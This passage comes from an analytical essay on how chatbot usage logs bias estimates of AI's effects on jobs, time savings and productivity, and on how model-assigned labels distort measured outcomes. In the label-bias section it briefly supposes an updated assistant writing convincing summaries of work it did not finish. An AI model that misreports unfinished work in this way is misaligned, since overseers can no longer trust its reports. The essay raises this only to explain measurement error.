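This evidence is weaker than it looks. None of the three API estimates is statistically significant, and when Yin and Ogut used API conversation shares without the task ratings, the estimates were negative. Under their formula, a fall can become a rise only if λ is negative, which would mean that the API score tends to be lower for occupations that are truly more exposed. The channels also differ in more than their users, because the classifier receives whole conversations from one and isolated prompts from the other. The spread from 0.12 to 0.22 is better evidence that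 the source of the conversations matters.

### Reweighting to a target population

An analyst who knows how a user base differs from the population of interest can easily correct part of the problem. Suppose 300 of the support firm's 1,000 agents handle technical tickets and 700 handle billing, but technical agents produce 80% of the assistant's conversations. The assistant succeeds in 70% of technical conversations and 40% of billing conversations, so the success rate in the log is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 40% = 64%.

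The representation ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.3 = 2.7 for technical agents and 0.2 ÷ 0.7 = 0.29 for billing agents. Dividing each group's share of conversations by its ratio gives its share of the staff. Weighting the groups' success rates by these staff shares gives 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 40% = 49%. This is a better estimate for the whole desk if the billing tickets in the log resemble the rest of the billing work. If agents use the assistant only for their easiest billing tickets, 49% is still too high.

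Yin and Ogut apply the same idea to exposure scores. Dividing the score by ψ gives E(o) + η/ψ + u/ψ. This removes the error from the mix of occupations but not the error from the choice of tasks within them. With the composite score, the estimated fall in employment shrank from 0.14 to 0.01 points (93%) and was no longer distinguishable from zero. With a score built from Microsoft Copilot conversations, which match the workforce more closely, it shrank from 0.19 to 0.11 points (42%). In a separate test against official projections of job growth from 2024 to 2034, reweighting reduced the association from 0.70 to 0.38 points.

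Some of this shrinkage may reflect occupation size rather than a correction. Before reweighting, the composite ranked statistical assistants, computer programmers and actuaries among the most exposed occupations. Afterwards, customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers, all very large occupations, ranked highest. A score that rises with an occupation's size helps find where most of the exposed workers are, but it is a weaker measure of how exposed each worker is. If the reweighted composite partly tracks size, that alone could weaken its link with employment.

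Yin and Ogut treat the original and reweighted estimates as bounds on the true effect. For a one-standard-deviation rise in exposure, the bounds are a fall in employment of 0.01 to 0.14 points, or 0.38 to 0.70 points of projected growth. The bounds are valid only under what the paper calls a maintained ordering condition: the choice of tasks within occupations must bias the estimate in the same direction as the mix of occupations does, and must not reverse the order of the two estimates.

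The condition is plausible if early adopters choose high-payoff tasks wherever they work. It could fail if, say, programmers dominate a consumer app but confidentiality rules keep them from using it for their most suitable tasks. The mix of occupations would then overstate programmers' exposure and the choice of tasks would understate it, so the true effect could lie outside the bounds. Yin and Ogut say that nobody can check the condition with the data platforms currently release, and that the interval is not a causal estimate.

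They also tried a score that uses no logs, the share of workers in each occupation who report using AI at work. A one-standard-deviation increase in this share was associated with projected job growth that was 1.67 points *higher*. This doesn't refute the bounds, because reported use isn't the same as exposure. But anyone who cites a link between "AI exposure" and jobs needs to say whether the measure was exposure or reported use.

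### What workers report

In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) analyse four later, much more detailed rounds of that survey, conducted from August 2025 to May 2026 with about 5,000 US adults in each. They identified each worker's occupation, listed its ten most important tasks in O*NET, a US government database of what jobs involve, and asked workers which of those tasks they did and which they used generative AI for.

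The survey's results on AI use at work are very different from those from chat logs. Across 332 kinds of task, each task's share of AI use in the survey correlated at 0.34 with its share in Claude's logs, 0.11 with ChatGPT's and 0.10 with Copilot's. The companies' logs also correlate weakly with one another, at between 0.08 and 0.38. The ten most common tasks made up 22% of AI use in the survey and between 46% and 61% in the logs.

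Much of the disagreement seems to come from the labels. O*NET defines tasks partly by their purpose, but a classifier usually sees only the chat, not the user's job. If a lawyer asks ChatGPT to tighten a contract, the lawyer is drafting a legal document, but the classifier may well label the chat as editing. "Edit written materials or documents" makes up 15% of ChatGPT use, although only 2.4% of workers have jobs for which O*NET lists that task. In each comparison between the survey and a log, a single task accounts for at least half of the total squared disagreement. The companies also label chats differently. According to *Where can AI be used?* (2026), Anthropic used Claude to place conversations in its own hierarchy of tasks, while Microsoft and OpenAI used GPT-4o and GPT-5 mini to match them to a coarser O*NET list.

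This is also a problem for ψ, because Yin and Ogut's occupation shares come from the tasks in conversations rather than users' job titles. Managers made up 23% of respondents to Anthropic's survey of Claude users, but they appear underrepresented when measured by tasks, since management tasks make up about 4% of Claude sessions, compared with 7% of US employment. Managers may be keener to answer surveys, but many of them probably use Claude for writing or coding, which a classifier then assigns to writers and programmers.

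Even with perfect labels, shares of chats would not measure rates of adoption. As Bick and colleagues explain, a task's share of chats depends on how common the task is, how many workers use AI for it, and how many chats each instance takes. For example, refunds and complaints might be equally common, with half of support agents using the assistant for refunds and half using it for complaints. If a refund takes one chat and a complaint takes four, complaints will make up 80% of the log even though the adoption rates are equal.

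The survey is limited because it relies on self-reports from a paid online panel and covers at most ten tasks per person. The dates in the comparison also differ, with Claude data from a March 2025 release and Copilot data from 2024. The survey is still the better source for the share of workers who use AI for a given task, because it includes people who don't use AI. Logs are better for studying in detail what people do in the product.

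### Conversations that never reach the analysis

Studies of AI at work usually exclude personal conversations, which can be a large share of usage. The AI Observatory, an academic project that pools chats whose users consented to research, holds 24,521 conversations between 5,000 users and 52 models from 2023 to 2025, as Guo reports in *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*. Roughly half of these conversations had nothing to do with work, according to Ready Thoughts' *Bell Captains and Uber Drivers Already Know What a New AI Study* (2026), so a work-only filter would discard them.

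More than 70% of consumer ChatGPT messages are unrelated to work, compared with 54% of Claude.ai conversations and 26% of API records in Anthropic's January data. Excluding conversations unrelated to work would remove many of those that matter most for claims about benefit or harm. Health is the largest subject in Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, a study of ChatGPT conversations from US volunteers, and accounts for one conversation in ten.

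The Observatory has only about 470 conversations per model on average, across 52 models, and all the conversations predate the models that people use now. People who agree to share their chats may also differ from those who refuse. The creators of WildChat, for example, gathered conversations by offering free chatbots on Hugging Face, a site for sharing machine-learning models. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that WildChat's users are probably more technical than average. The Rutgers panel is larger and more recent, with 3.4 million conversations from July 2025 to June 2026, but it covers only ChatGPT use by Americans who opted in.

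Companies apply their own filters before outsiders see any data. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), an academic study of 249,834 Claude.ai conversations, states that Anthropic first removed conversations that broke its usage policies, which were fewer than 5%. This hardly matters for a study of politeness or learning, but it could affect a claim about misuse more than anything else in the method. Suppose 300 of 10,000 conversations contain harmful requests and a filter removes 240 of them. The remaining data show a rate of 60 ÷ 9,760, or 0.6%, when the true rate is 3%. If a better filter removes 280 the following year, the published rate falls to 0.2% even though users and the model behave as before.

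Other exclusions affect whom the results describe. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026) draws on 105,000 conversations with Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version built into Microsoft's office software, and leaves out educational institutions and data subject to the company's EU Data Boundary restrictions. Its comparison of industries uses a sample of companies that had already adopted Copilot widely and kept using it. This suits a study of how established users work, but it can't show what an average bank or manufacturer would gain, because the sample leaves out companies that tried Copilot and gave up.

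### A test of voting answers

The product surface can also determine what a safety test measures. In an invented example, a nonprofit uses the developer interface to ask a chatbot questions about how to vote, and finds that 30% of the answers are wrong or outdated. The chatbot's developer replies that some safeguards may have been inactive on that interface. The nonprofit responds that it got similar results in the chat app.

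The developer's objection is reasonable in principle. A chat app can add instructions, web search and safety features that a bare API request lacks, and an ordinary voter is more likely to use the app. If the results are similar, though, the missing safeguards can't explain much of the error rate. A study could settle this by putting the same questions to the API and the app on the same days and publishing the two error rates separately. If the chatbot were wrong 30% of the time on the API and 28% in the app, the safeguards would make little difference. If the app's figure were 12%, the API test would put the risk to the app's users at two and a half times its true level. The API result would still be relevant to voters who reach the same model through another company's product, which may not have the same safeguards.

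### What a report should disclose

Readers can judge how far a result from usage logs applies elsewhere only if the report states:

- which surfaces the data cover, which ones the company left out, and roughly how much of total use each accounts for;
- whether a record is a message, a prompt with its response, a whole conversation or a person;
- the exact dates, with any product launches, price changes or new models in that period (even the days of the week matter, since personal use of Claude rises from about 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends);
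- which models ran on each surface, and which instructions, tools and safeguards were active;
- every rule for excluding conversations, how many each rule removed and, for a safety claim, how much harm the removed conversations contained;
- the smallest group that the privacy rules allow into the results (in Anthropic's January report, a cluster of similar requests needed at least 500 conversations and 250 accounts, so rarer behaviour could not appear as a cluster of its own);
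- whether users gave their occupations or a classifier inferred them from the text;
- the population that the claim is about, the representation ratio for each main group in it, and the result both before and after reweighting.

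## Time savings estimated from transcripts, and what they imply for output

Anthropic estimated that Claude cuts the time a task takes by about 80%. It had a model read each transcript and guess how long the work would have taken a person alone, which supplies the missing Y(0). This takes little enough work to do for every occupation at once. But the guess may be wrong, and even if it is right, the time saved in a chat may add very little to a firm's output.

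### Two estimates for each conversation

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) sampled 100,000 conversations from the Free, Pro and Max plans of Claude.ai and asked Claude for two estimates per conversation. The first was how many hours a competent professional would need for the same tasks, given the right skills, background information and tools. The second was how many minutes the user had spent, considering the number and complexity of the messages, realistic typing and reading speeds, and time to think and review. Claude wrote a few sentences of reasoning before each estimate. The study then grouped the conversations by O*NET task and took the median estimate for each task.

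By these estimates, the average task would take about 90 minutes without AI, and Claude saves about 80% of that. The saving is 1 − (time with AI ÷ time without AI), and the time savings factor is time without AI ÷ time with AI, so a saving of 80% is a factor of 5. Savings vary widely across tasks. Claude estimated that curriculum development work that would take 4.5 hours without AI took users 11 minutes. The estimated saving was about 95% for compiling information from reports, but only 20% for checking diagnostic images.

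Both times are guesses, although an analyst could have measured the second at least roughly from the message times in the log.

The first question is also about a professional rather than the user. A user without the professional's skills might have needed much longer, or might never have managed the task. In Anthropic's January 2026 report, Claude judged that users could have done the task without it for 96% of requests about managing everyday life and 82% of requests about software. For the other 18% of software requests, the user would probably have had to hire someone or give up, and hours saved is a poor measure of Claude's effect in either case. For a specialist, the estimate of time needed without AI is too high, since someone who writes the same kind of contract every week is faster than a generic competent lawyer.

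### How accurate the estimates are

Anthropic first tested whether Claude's answers depend on the wording of the question. On 1,800 conversations per version, time estimates from differently worded prompts had correlations of 0.89 to 0.93 (on a log scale, which compares times by their ratios). This shows that Claude's estimates are consistent, but they could still all be wrong in the same way.

The more informative test used 1,000 tickets from open-source software projects. Developers had estimated in advance how long each ticket would take, then tracked their actual time. Claude saw only each ticket's title and description.

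| | Rank correlation with actual time | Correlation of log times |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' own estimates | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shown ten solved examples | 0.39 | 0.48 |

A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the estimates put the tickets in exactly the right order of length, and 0 would mean that they were no help in ordering them. Claude's rank correlation was only slightly lower than the developers', which is impressive given how much more the developers knew about the code. The gap was larger on the log scale.

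The 80% figure depends most on the level of the estimates, which neither correlation tests. If Claude doubled every estimate of the time without AI, both correlations would stay the same, but every time savings factor would double. Suppose Claude estimates that a task takes 90 minutes without AI when it really takes 45, and the user spends 18 minutes on it with Claude. The saving is then 60%, not 80%. Anthropic found that Claude tended to overestimate, and concluded that real tasks may be slightly shorter than Claude reports. The test also covers only software tasks, and only the time without AI. Anthropic had no tracked times to check the estimates of how long users spent with Claude.

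Claude also overestimated how long short tickets took and underestimated how long long ones took. This compression can hide real differences in savings between tasks. Suppose a 15-minute task takes 10 minutes with AI and a six-hour task takes one hour, so the true savings are 33% and 83%. If Claude estimates the unaided times at 30 minutes and three hours, both savings come out at 67%. Compression will therefore tend to exaggerate the typical saving where most tasks are short and understate it where most are long.

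### Work outside the chat

Anthropic says the most notable omission from its analysis is the time people spend outside the conversation. The second prompt told Claude to include time spent implementing suggestions or running code elsewhere, if directly relevant. But nothing in the transcript shows how long that took, so Claude's figure for it could only be a guess.

A small amount of work outside the chat can greatly reduce the time saved. If a 90-minute task takes 18 minutes in the chat, the saving is 1 − 18/90 = 80%. If the user then spends 30 minutes checking the result, the total is 48 minutes and the saving is 1 − 48/90 = 47%. The time savings factor falls from 5 to 1.9. With 72 minutes of outside work, the saving is zero.

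Anthropic notes that randomised trials have typically found smaller savings than its own estimate, including 56%, 40%, 26%, 14% and one result below zero. It suggests work done outside the chat and the older models used in those trials as possible reasons. For the 90-minute task, about 49 minutes of outside work would bring the saving down to 26%. That doesn't seem like a lot for a legal memo in which someone has to look up every citation, but it would be for a translation that the user can read through once. The amount of checking done outside the chat differs between kinds of work, so the ranking of occupations by time saved is uncertain as well as the average.

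### Seven people's coding transcripts

In February 2026, METR published a similar analysis of 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff had produced in January. The analysis improved on Anthropic's method in a few ways.

GPT-4o first shortened each transcript but kept the code changes. GPT-5 then estimated how long an experienced engineer, already familiar with the project, would have needed to produce the *net successful* output. This excluded work the user rejected or abandoned, bugs the agent introduced and then fixed, and time spent configuring agents, which nobody working by hand would need to do.

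METR used timestamps to estimate how long people worked with AI. It divided the day into ten-minute windows and counted every window in which the person typed at least one message. Someone who writes to the agent at 10:01 and 10:31, and reads code in another program in between, is counted as working for 20 minutes. This is better than guessing the time from the text, but it misses some of the time spent reviewing.

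Dividing the estimated time without AI by the time spent with it, for each person and day, gave factors of about 1.5 to 13, depending on the person, or savings of 33% to 92%. The person with the highest factor also ran the most agents in parallel, averaging at least 2.3 main agents at a time, compared with 1.05 to 1.52 for the other six. Because METR counted each window of time once, however many agents were running, parallel work raises the factor quickly. If an engineer starts three agents in the same ten minutes, and each does a job that would take 40 minutes by hand, the factor is 120 ÷ 10 = 12. But someone still has to review three sets of changes, which can delay a whole team.

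METR checked the model's time estimates against 34 human ones. Four staff members estimated times for 26 of their own transcripts, and one person estimated another eight from the finished work. The model was usually within a factor of two or three, and the log correlation was 0.83. That is higher than in Anthropic's ticket test, but the two aren't comparable because METR's staff were also estimating and hadn't timed themselves working without AI. In most of the 34 cases, the model's estimate was longer than the human's. METR also asked several staff members at the end of a day how much faster Claude Code had made them. All of their answers were below the calculated speedup factor, and most were below its 90% confidence interval.

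The author therefore treats the factor as a "soft upper bound" on how much more productive these people became. The model tends to count a task as successful if the user left without complaining. It reads each transcript separately, so it can miss a second session that redoes or undoes the first. METR's staff also mostly work on things they specialise in, which they would do faster than the engineer described in the prompt. The bound is soft because a few errors could go the other way. For example, someone might gain even more from AI in a chat app that the analysis didn't cover, though the author thinks this is unlikely for these seven people.

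The method's estimates are off by a factor of two or three, so it can't distinguish a 2-fold speedup from a 3-fold one for a single person. METR claims only that it can help distinguish whether people are working at the same speed as before or 10 or 100 times faster.

### Work that people would not have done by hand

The time savings factor assumes that the person would have done the same tasks without AI, but often they wouldn't have. When a task takes less time, people do more of it, including things that weren't worth the trouble before, such as building a dashboard or a small tool. METR calls this task substitution. It cites an internal Anthropic survey in which 27% of the work employees did with Claude was work they would not otherwise have done. In METR's own validation sample, one staff member put 3.5 of 8 completed code changes in this category, and these changes made up about 47%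 of that person's estimated time without AI.

Suppose an engineer spends 4 hours with a coding agent: 2 on necessary fixes that would have taken 6 hours by hand, and 2 on optional tools that would have taken 10. The log shows 16 hours of work done in 4, a fourfold speedup.

But the tools are presumably worth less than 10 hours of work, since the engineer would never have spent that long on them, and at least two hours, since the engineer did choose to spend two. The four hours therefore produced something worth between 6 + 2 = 8 and 6 + 10 = 16 hours, a gain of 2 to 4 times. If the tools turn out to be useless, the gain falls to 1.5 times. A transcript can't show the true gain, because it records what people made but not how much anyone wanted it.

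The extra work that comes from task substitution can still be worthwhile. A tool that takes an afternoon to build instead of a fortnight may be the most valuable thing an engineer makes all year. But its value comes from what it does for people, not from the hours it would have taken to build by hand.

### From half a day to a whole day

People also do some of their work without AI. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours a day coding with Claude Code, at a time savings factor of 4, and four hours in meetings. Without AI, the same work would take 4 × 4 + 4 × 1 = 20 hours. The researcher did it in eight, so the overall factor is 20 / 8 = 2.5.

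Even 2.5 is generous, because it treats four times as much code as four times as valuable, even though the amount of discussion stays the same. Suppose the researcher needs an hour of meetings for every hour's worth of coding, measured at the pace without AI. Work that used to take four hours of coding and four of meetings now takes 1 + 4 = 5 hours, so the gain is 8 ÷ 5 = 1.6. The two answers differ because "half the day" describes the researcher's time with AI in the first calculation and without it in the second. A usage log covers only the hours with AI, so an analyst who wants the second figure also needs a record of how people spent their time before they used it.

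### From tasks to the economy

Anthropic also used its estimates to calculate that Claude could add 1.8 percentage points to annual US labour productivity growth for ten years. This would double the growth rate, which has been 1.8% a year since 2019.

The calculation uses Hulten's theorem, a standard result in economics. It holds that when one activity becomes slightly more efficient, total output rises by roughly that improvement times the activity's share of the economy. Applied to tasks, it gives:

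Gain = sum over occupations of [share of all wages × sum over tasks of (share of working time × ln(time without AI ÷ time with AI))]

Claude estimated, for example, that programmers spend 23% of their time writing and maintaining code. If AI makes that work five times as fast, ln(5) = 1.61 and the gain for programmers is 0.23 × 1.61 = 0.37. If programmers earned 1% of all wages (an invented figure), they would add 0.0037, or about 0.4%, to the national total. Adding up all occupations gives a one-off gain, which Anthropic spread over ten years, the time it assumed AI would take to reach every workplace. An increase of 1.8% a year for ten years comes to nearly 20%. The formula gives a gain of that size if about 11% of all paid working time becomes five times as fast, which isn't an outlandish amount. Software developers account for 19% of the gain, and restaurants, construction and retail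 for very little.

The result depends on several assumptions besides the accuracy of Claude's time estimates:

- The whole economy adopts AI within ten years, but neither the models nor people's skill in using them improves.
- The saving in the log applies to every instance of a task, including all those that nobody has brought to Claude. If lawyers ask for help only with simple letters, the formula still speeds up the difficult ones.
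- Claude's guesses about how workers divide their week are right.
- People use the time they save for work that is just as productive.

Anthropic describes the figure as an exercise, not a prediction. It suggests 1.8% could be an approximate lower bound as AI improves, because the calculation leaves out future models. That is possible, but other assumptions push the figure up, and we can't tell from the log which effect is larger.

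A task either counts in full or not at all, however rarely people use Claude for it, so the result depends heavily on how often a task must appear before it counts. For its January report, Anthropic had ten times as many conversations and included tasks that appeared at least 200 times in a million, which again gave an estimate of 1.8 points a year. But Anthropic explains that it chose this cutoff because it reproduced the earlier result, so the second estimate doesn't confirm the first. If it had included every task with at least 15 appearances, the estimate would have been about 5 points.

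### Failures and bottlenecks

The January report also addressed two objections to the original calculation. One was that Claude sometimes fails. Claude judged that it had succeeded in 67% of Claude.ai conversations and 49% of API records. When Anthropic multiplied each task's gain by its success rate, the estimated increase fell from 1.8 percentage points a year to 1.2 on Claude.ai data and 1.0 on API data.

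This adjustment treats a failure as if the person had never tried AI. In practice, a failed attempt takes time, and the work still has to get done. In the earlier example, the user spends 18 minutes in the chat on a 90-minute task. If Claude fails one time in three and the user then does the task by hand, the average time is 18 + 90/3 = 48 minutes. That is a saving of 47%, the same as if every task needed half an hour of checking. Anthropic's method takes two thirds of the logarithmic gain, which gives a saving of about 66%. Anthropic justifies this by arguing that workers may use AI only for the parts of a task where it is effective. Experienced users may well do this, but a failed conversation suggests that the user misjudged where AI would be effective.

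The other objection was that some tasks can't be replaced by more of another. A teacher who plans lessons faster still spends the same hours in the classroom. To allow for this, Anthropic combined the speedups within each occupation using a formula with a parameter σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another:

Speedup of the job = (sum of w × s^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

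Here w is a task's share of working time and s is its speedup. When σ = 1, the formula reduces to the original method. Suppose AI makes a fifth of someone's job five times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. With σ = 1, the person becomes 38% more productive. With σ = 0.5, where the slower tasks limit the gain from the faster ones, the gain is 19%. With σ = 1.5, where the person can shift towards what AI does well, it is 49%.

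For the economy, Anthropic estimated an increase of 0.7 to 0.9 percentage points a year with σ = 0.5, and 2.2 to 2.6 with σ = 1.5. Accounting for both bottlenecks and failures gave 0.8 on Claude.ai data and 0.6 on API data. Usage logs can't be used to measure σ, because it depends on how firms organise work, which may change once AI reduces the cost of some tasks. The same conversations are therefore consistent with estimates from 0.6 to 2.6 points a year, before any correction for work outside the chat or for tasks that people would otherwise have skipped.

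### What executives and economists see

Surveys and national statistics show much smaller gains. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. About 69% of their firms used AI, but 89% of the executives said it had not affected their firm's productivity over the past three years. The average reported effect was a gain of 0.29%.

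These answers are also judgements about a counterfactual, and they are coarse. Executives chose between no impact and four ranges, and the researchers scored any gain below 5% as 2.5%. If an executive believed that AI had raised productivity by 0.5%, the answer would be scored as either zero or 2.5%. Still, it is hard to believe that nine in ten executives would miss a gain of 10 or 20%.

They do expect more soon, with an average forecast of a 1.4% gain over the next three years. US executives expect 2.25%, or about 0.75% a year, which is within the range of 0.6 to 1.2 that Anthropic estimated after allowing for failures. This agreement is weak evidence, since executives may have based their forecasts on the same sort of public claims.

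In a November 2026 review of the national evidence, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, four Federal Reserve staff economists conclude that AI's effect on aggregate productivity growth appears small so far (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026). US productivity has grown faster in recent years, but they attribute this mostly to factors that predate generative AI. They also find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. According to a summary of the paper on a Chinese financial news site, 金融界's *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* (2026), more than 40% of US workers use AI at work, but only about 10% do so every day. Carollo and colleagues still expect large and lasting effects eventually. Most of their analysis dates from June 2026 and so doesn't reflect later changes.

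Some economists read the national figures differently. A March 2026 update to Imas's *What is the impact of AI on productivity*, an economist's running review of the evidence, argues that revised aggregate data were already showing signs of gains from AI. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) points to that sector, where productivity has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived. In *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter*, Cakir Melek and Miller (2026) found that productivity has grown faster in industries that use more AI, but that AI adoption explains little of the change in how much each industry contributes to the total.

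Yotzov and colleagues found that AI use was more common among firms with higher productivity and among firms whose productivity grew faster in 2025. Self-selection probably explains some of the link between AI use and productivity growth, as it does for individual users.

### How all of these can be true

A chatbot can save 80% of the time on each task it is used for while the firm gains almost nothing. For example, an insurer might have 1,000 office staff who each work 40 hours a week, 400 of whom use a chatbot for four tasks a week. Each of those tasks takes 18 minutes with the chatbot and would take 90 by hand. Each row of the table adds one correction to those above it.

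| | Hours saved per user per week | Share of all staff hours |
|---|---|---|
| Chat time only, as in the log | 4.8 | 4.8% |
| Each task also needs 30 minutes of checking | 2.8 | 2.8% |
| Users would have skipped one task in four without AI, and it has no value | 1.3 | 1.3% |
| Half of the saved time goes into more output | 0.65 | 0.65% |

In the third row, the users' necessary work would have taken 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 hours by hand. All four tasks take 4 × 48 minutes, or 3.2 hours, with the chatbot, so the saving is 1.3 hours. The share in the last column is small even in the first row because most of the staff don't use the chatbot, and those who do spend most of the week on other things.

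Output at the insurer rises by about 0.65%. Yotzov and colleagues defined productivity as sales per employee, and sales may not rise even by that much. If staff answer letters sooner but the firm sells the same number of policies, sales per employee don't change, and an executive can truthfully report no impact. Any rise in sales may also be delayed. In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 US executives and found that measured gains lag behind the gains executives perceive. They think the most likely reason is that revenue takes time to arrive.

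The periods differ too. Anthropic's 1.8% forecast assumes that the whole economy adopts AI over ten years, while the executives reported on the previous three years, when many firms had barely started using it. The survey and the forecast therefore measure different things, and neither refutes the other.

However, the high figures could still be wrong even though the figures are compatible. If each task at the insurer needed 72 minutes of outside work, the chatbot would save no time, and the executive would give the same answer. We can't use aggregate data from a period of light use to distinguish a tool that saves 80% from one that saves 10%. Experiments that measure the whole task, including the checking, are much better for that.

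### Where transcript estimates are useful

Estimating time savings from transcripts is cheaper than running trials because the transcripts already exist. A model can also score 100,000 of them across hundreds of kinds of work, while a trial usually covers one narrow job. METR turned to transcripts partly because experiments on coding tools have become more expensive, as participants lose more and more by working without AI. Its own randomised trial also had developers work on one issue at a time, so it would miss any gain from running several agents at once, whereas transcripts record people working as they normally do.

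Time savings estimated from transcripts are also a good source of hypotheses. If the estimates are 95% for compiling reports and 20% for checking diagnostic images, a researcher knows which to test first. METR suggests running the method alongside a randomised trial to find out how well the time savings factor predicts the measured gain. That result would be more useful than another million transcripts because it would show how far to discount all the other estimates.

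The method may be most useful for tracking change. If Claude's factors are always twice the true ones, a rise in the estimate from 4 to 6 means that the true factor rose from 2 to 3. The estimated growth of 50% is then correct even though both levels are wrong. This works only while the error stays the same. If a newer judge model gives longer unaided times, so that the later estimate is 2.4 times the true factor, the same rise from 4 to 6 means that the true factor grew by 25%, from 2 to 2.5.

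Errors can easily drift in this way. Anthropic changed the model that labels its conversations from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 between two reports, and had found earlier that different models give somewhat different labels. The averaging method matters too. The average unaided time for a Claude.ai task was 1.4 hours in the November study and 3.1 hours in the January report, but the data came from the same autumn, and tasks can't have doubled in length that quickly. The November study took the median for each type of task, which limits the influence of a few very long conversations and probably explains part of the difference. Users also change. As they hand over longer jobs, they may spend more time checking the work outside the chat, and as AI gets cheaper, they may give it more work of little value. Both would widen the gap between the estimated saving and the real one.

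A company can guard against changes in the judge by keeping a fixed set of old transcripts and rescoring them with each new model. If the new model's estimates of unaided time for the old set are 20% longer, the company divides its new factors by 1.2. In the example above, this reduces the estimate of 6 to 5, which gives the correct growth of 25% from 4. Rescoring can't detect a change in how long people spend checking, so the company would also need to time a random sample of tasks from start to finish.

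## Outcomes labelled by a model: how errors bias results and how to correct them

A time estimate is one kind of model-assigned label, meaning an outcome that an AI model assigns after reading a transcript. Many other labels are yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a task succeeded or whether a conversation was harmful. Every labeller makes mistakes, and although some of these average out over millions of conversations, the ones that matter most usually don't.

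### What averaging removes

Random errors in labels cancel in a large average, but systematic ones don't. If a model overestimates every task time by ten minutes, the average is ten minutes too high however many tasks there are.

With yes-or-no labels, even random mistakes usually bias the measured rate. Suppose an assistant succeeds in 60% of sessions, and the labeller correctly identifies 95% of the successes but also marks 20% of the failures as successes. In every 100 sessions, it misses 3 of the 60 successes and counts 8 of the 40 failures as successes, so the measured success rate is 65%. The 95% confidence interval around that rate includes the true rate with 100 sessions (about 56% to 74%) but not with a million (64.9% to 65.1%).

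Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, found this problem in 35,618 job postings that a language model had labelled as remote or not. With these labels, the estimated pay gap between remote and other jobs was nearly 40% too small. In 200 random resamples of the data, the usual 95% confidence interval never contained the true gap.

### Errors that are equal across groups, and errors that aren't

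Most causal claims compare two groups, such as sessions before and after a model update. Two rates describe the labeller: its sensitivity (the share of true cases it catches) and its specificity (the share of the other cases it correctly rejects). If both rates are the same in the two groups, then:

Measured gap = true gap × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, the multiplier is 0.95 + 0.80 − 1 = 0.75. If true success rises from 60% to 70%, measured success rises from 65% to 72.5%. The measured increase is 7.5 percentage points instead of 10, but it is in the right direction.

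Errors that differ between groups are more dangerous, because they can produce a gap where none exists. Suppose true success stays at 60% and the labeller still recognises 95% of successes, but after a model update it marks 30% of failures as successes instead of 20%, perhaps because the new assistant writes more convincing summaries of work it didn't finish. Measured success rises from 65% (57% + 8%) to 69% (57% + 12%), and the company could report a four-point improvement when the true rate hasn't changed.

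The measured gap between two groups equals the true gap plus the difference between the groups' average errors. *Large Language Models* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2024) gives the same result for regressions, showing that when a model labels the outcome, the bias depends on how its errors vary with the explanatory variables. A short derivation in *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) shows that a labeller can be right on average and still bias a comparison. If it scores the new model two points too high and the old one two points too low, its errors average zero but add four points to the gap.

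Overall accuracy is therefore a poor way to choose a labeller. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) simulated 10,000 patient records in which a drug's true effect on an adverse event was a logistic regression coefficient of 1.0.

| Labeller | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors in 15% of records | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses more events among treated patients | 93.6% | 0.37 |
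| Misses more events among untreated patients | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The least accurate labeller came closest to the truth.

Yang and Wang also reanalysed a randomised trial of a reading programme with 5,494 pupils, in which trained people had scored the pupils' essays. The original estimated effect on social studies essays was 0.44. When eight language models rescored the essays, the estimate was positive for every model but ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. The model whose scores correlated best with the human ones (0.73) did not give the estimate closest to the original 0.44.

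Repeating the analysis with a second labeller is an easy way to look for such problems. *RAW* (2026), a causal study of logs from deployed models, uses a model to label which conversations received the treatment. It repeated its main analysis with an independent classifier, and the broad pattern of results held. It also considered how much mislabelling related to the outcome would be needed to reverse each result. The second check matters because two labellers can share a bias. Ludwig and colleagues warn that different models are trained on overlapping data, so their errors are probably correlated, and agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent labellers.

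### When the outcome is rare

Harmful conversations are rare, so a classifier that is usually right can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose harm falls from 0.2% of conversations to 0.1%, and a classifier has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity. It flags:

- before: 0.2% × 0.90 + 99.8% × 0.01 = 1.18% of conversations
- after: 0.1% × 0.90 + 99.9% × 0.01 = 1.09% of conversations

Harm has halved, a drop of 0.1 percentage points. The flagged share has dropped by 0.09 points, which is less than a tenth of its starting value. The classifier's estimate of the absolute change is therefore close to the truth, but it greatly understates the relative change.

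A formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 recovers the true rate:

True rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the first month, this gives (0.0118 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ 0.89 = 0.2%. But the result depends heavily on the assumed specificity:

| Assumed specificity | Estimated rate of harm |
|---|---|
| 98.8% | below zero |
| 98.9% | 0.09% |
| 99.0% | 0.20% |
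| 99.1% | 0.31% |
| 99.2% | 0.42% |

Sensitivity matters far less. If it were 80% rather than 90%, the estimate would be 0.23%.

Few companies could know specificity this precisely. A company that reviewed 1,000 harmless conversations could estimate it only to within about 0.6 percentage points, and would need to review about 150,000 to get within 0.05 points. The trend is just as sensitive to small changes in specificity. If harm had stayed at 0.2%, a rise in specificity from 99% to 99.09% would still have lowered the flagged share from 1.18% to 1.09%.

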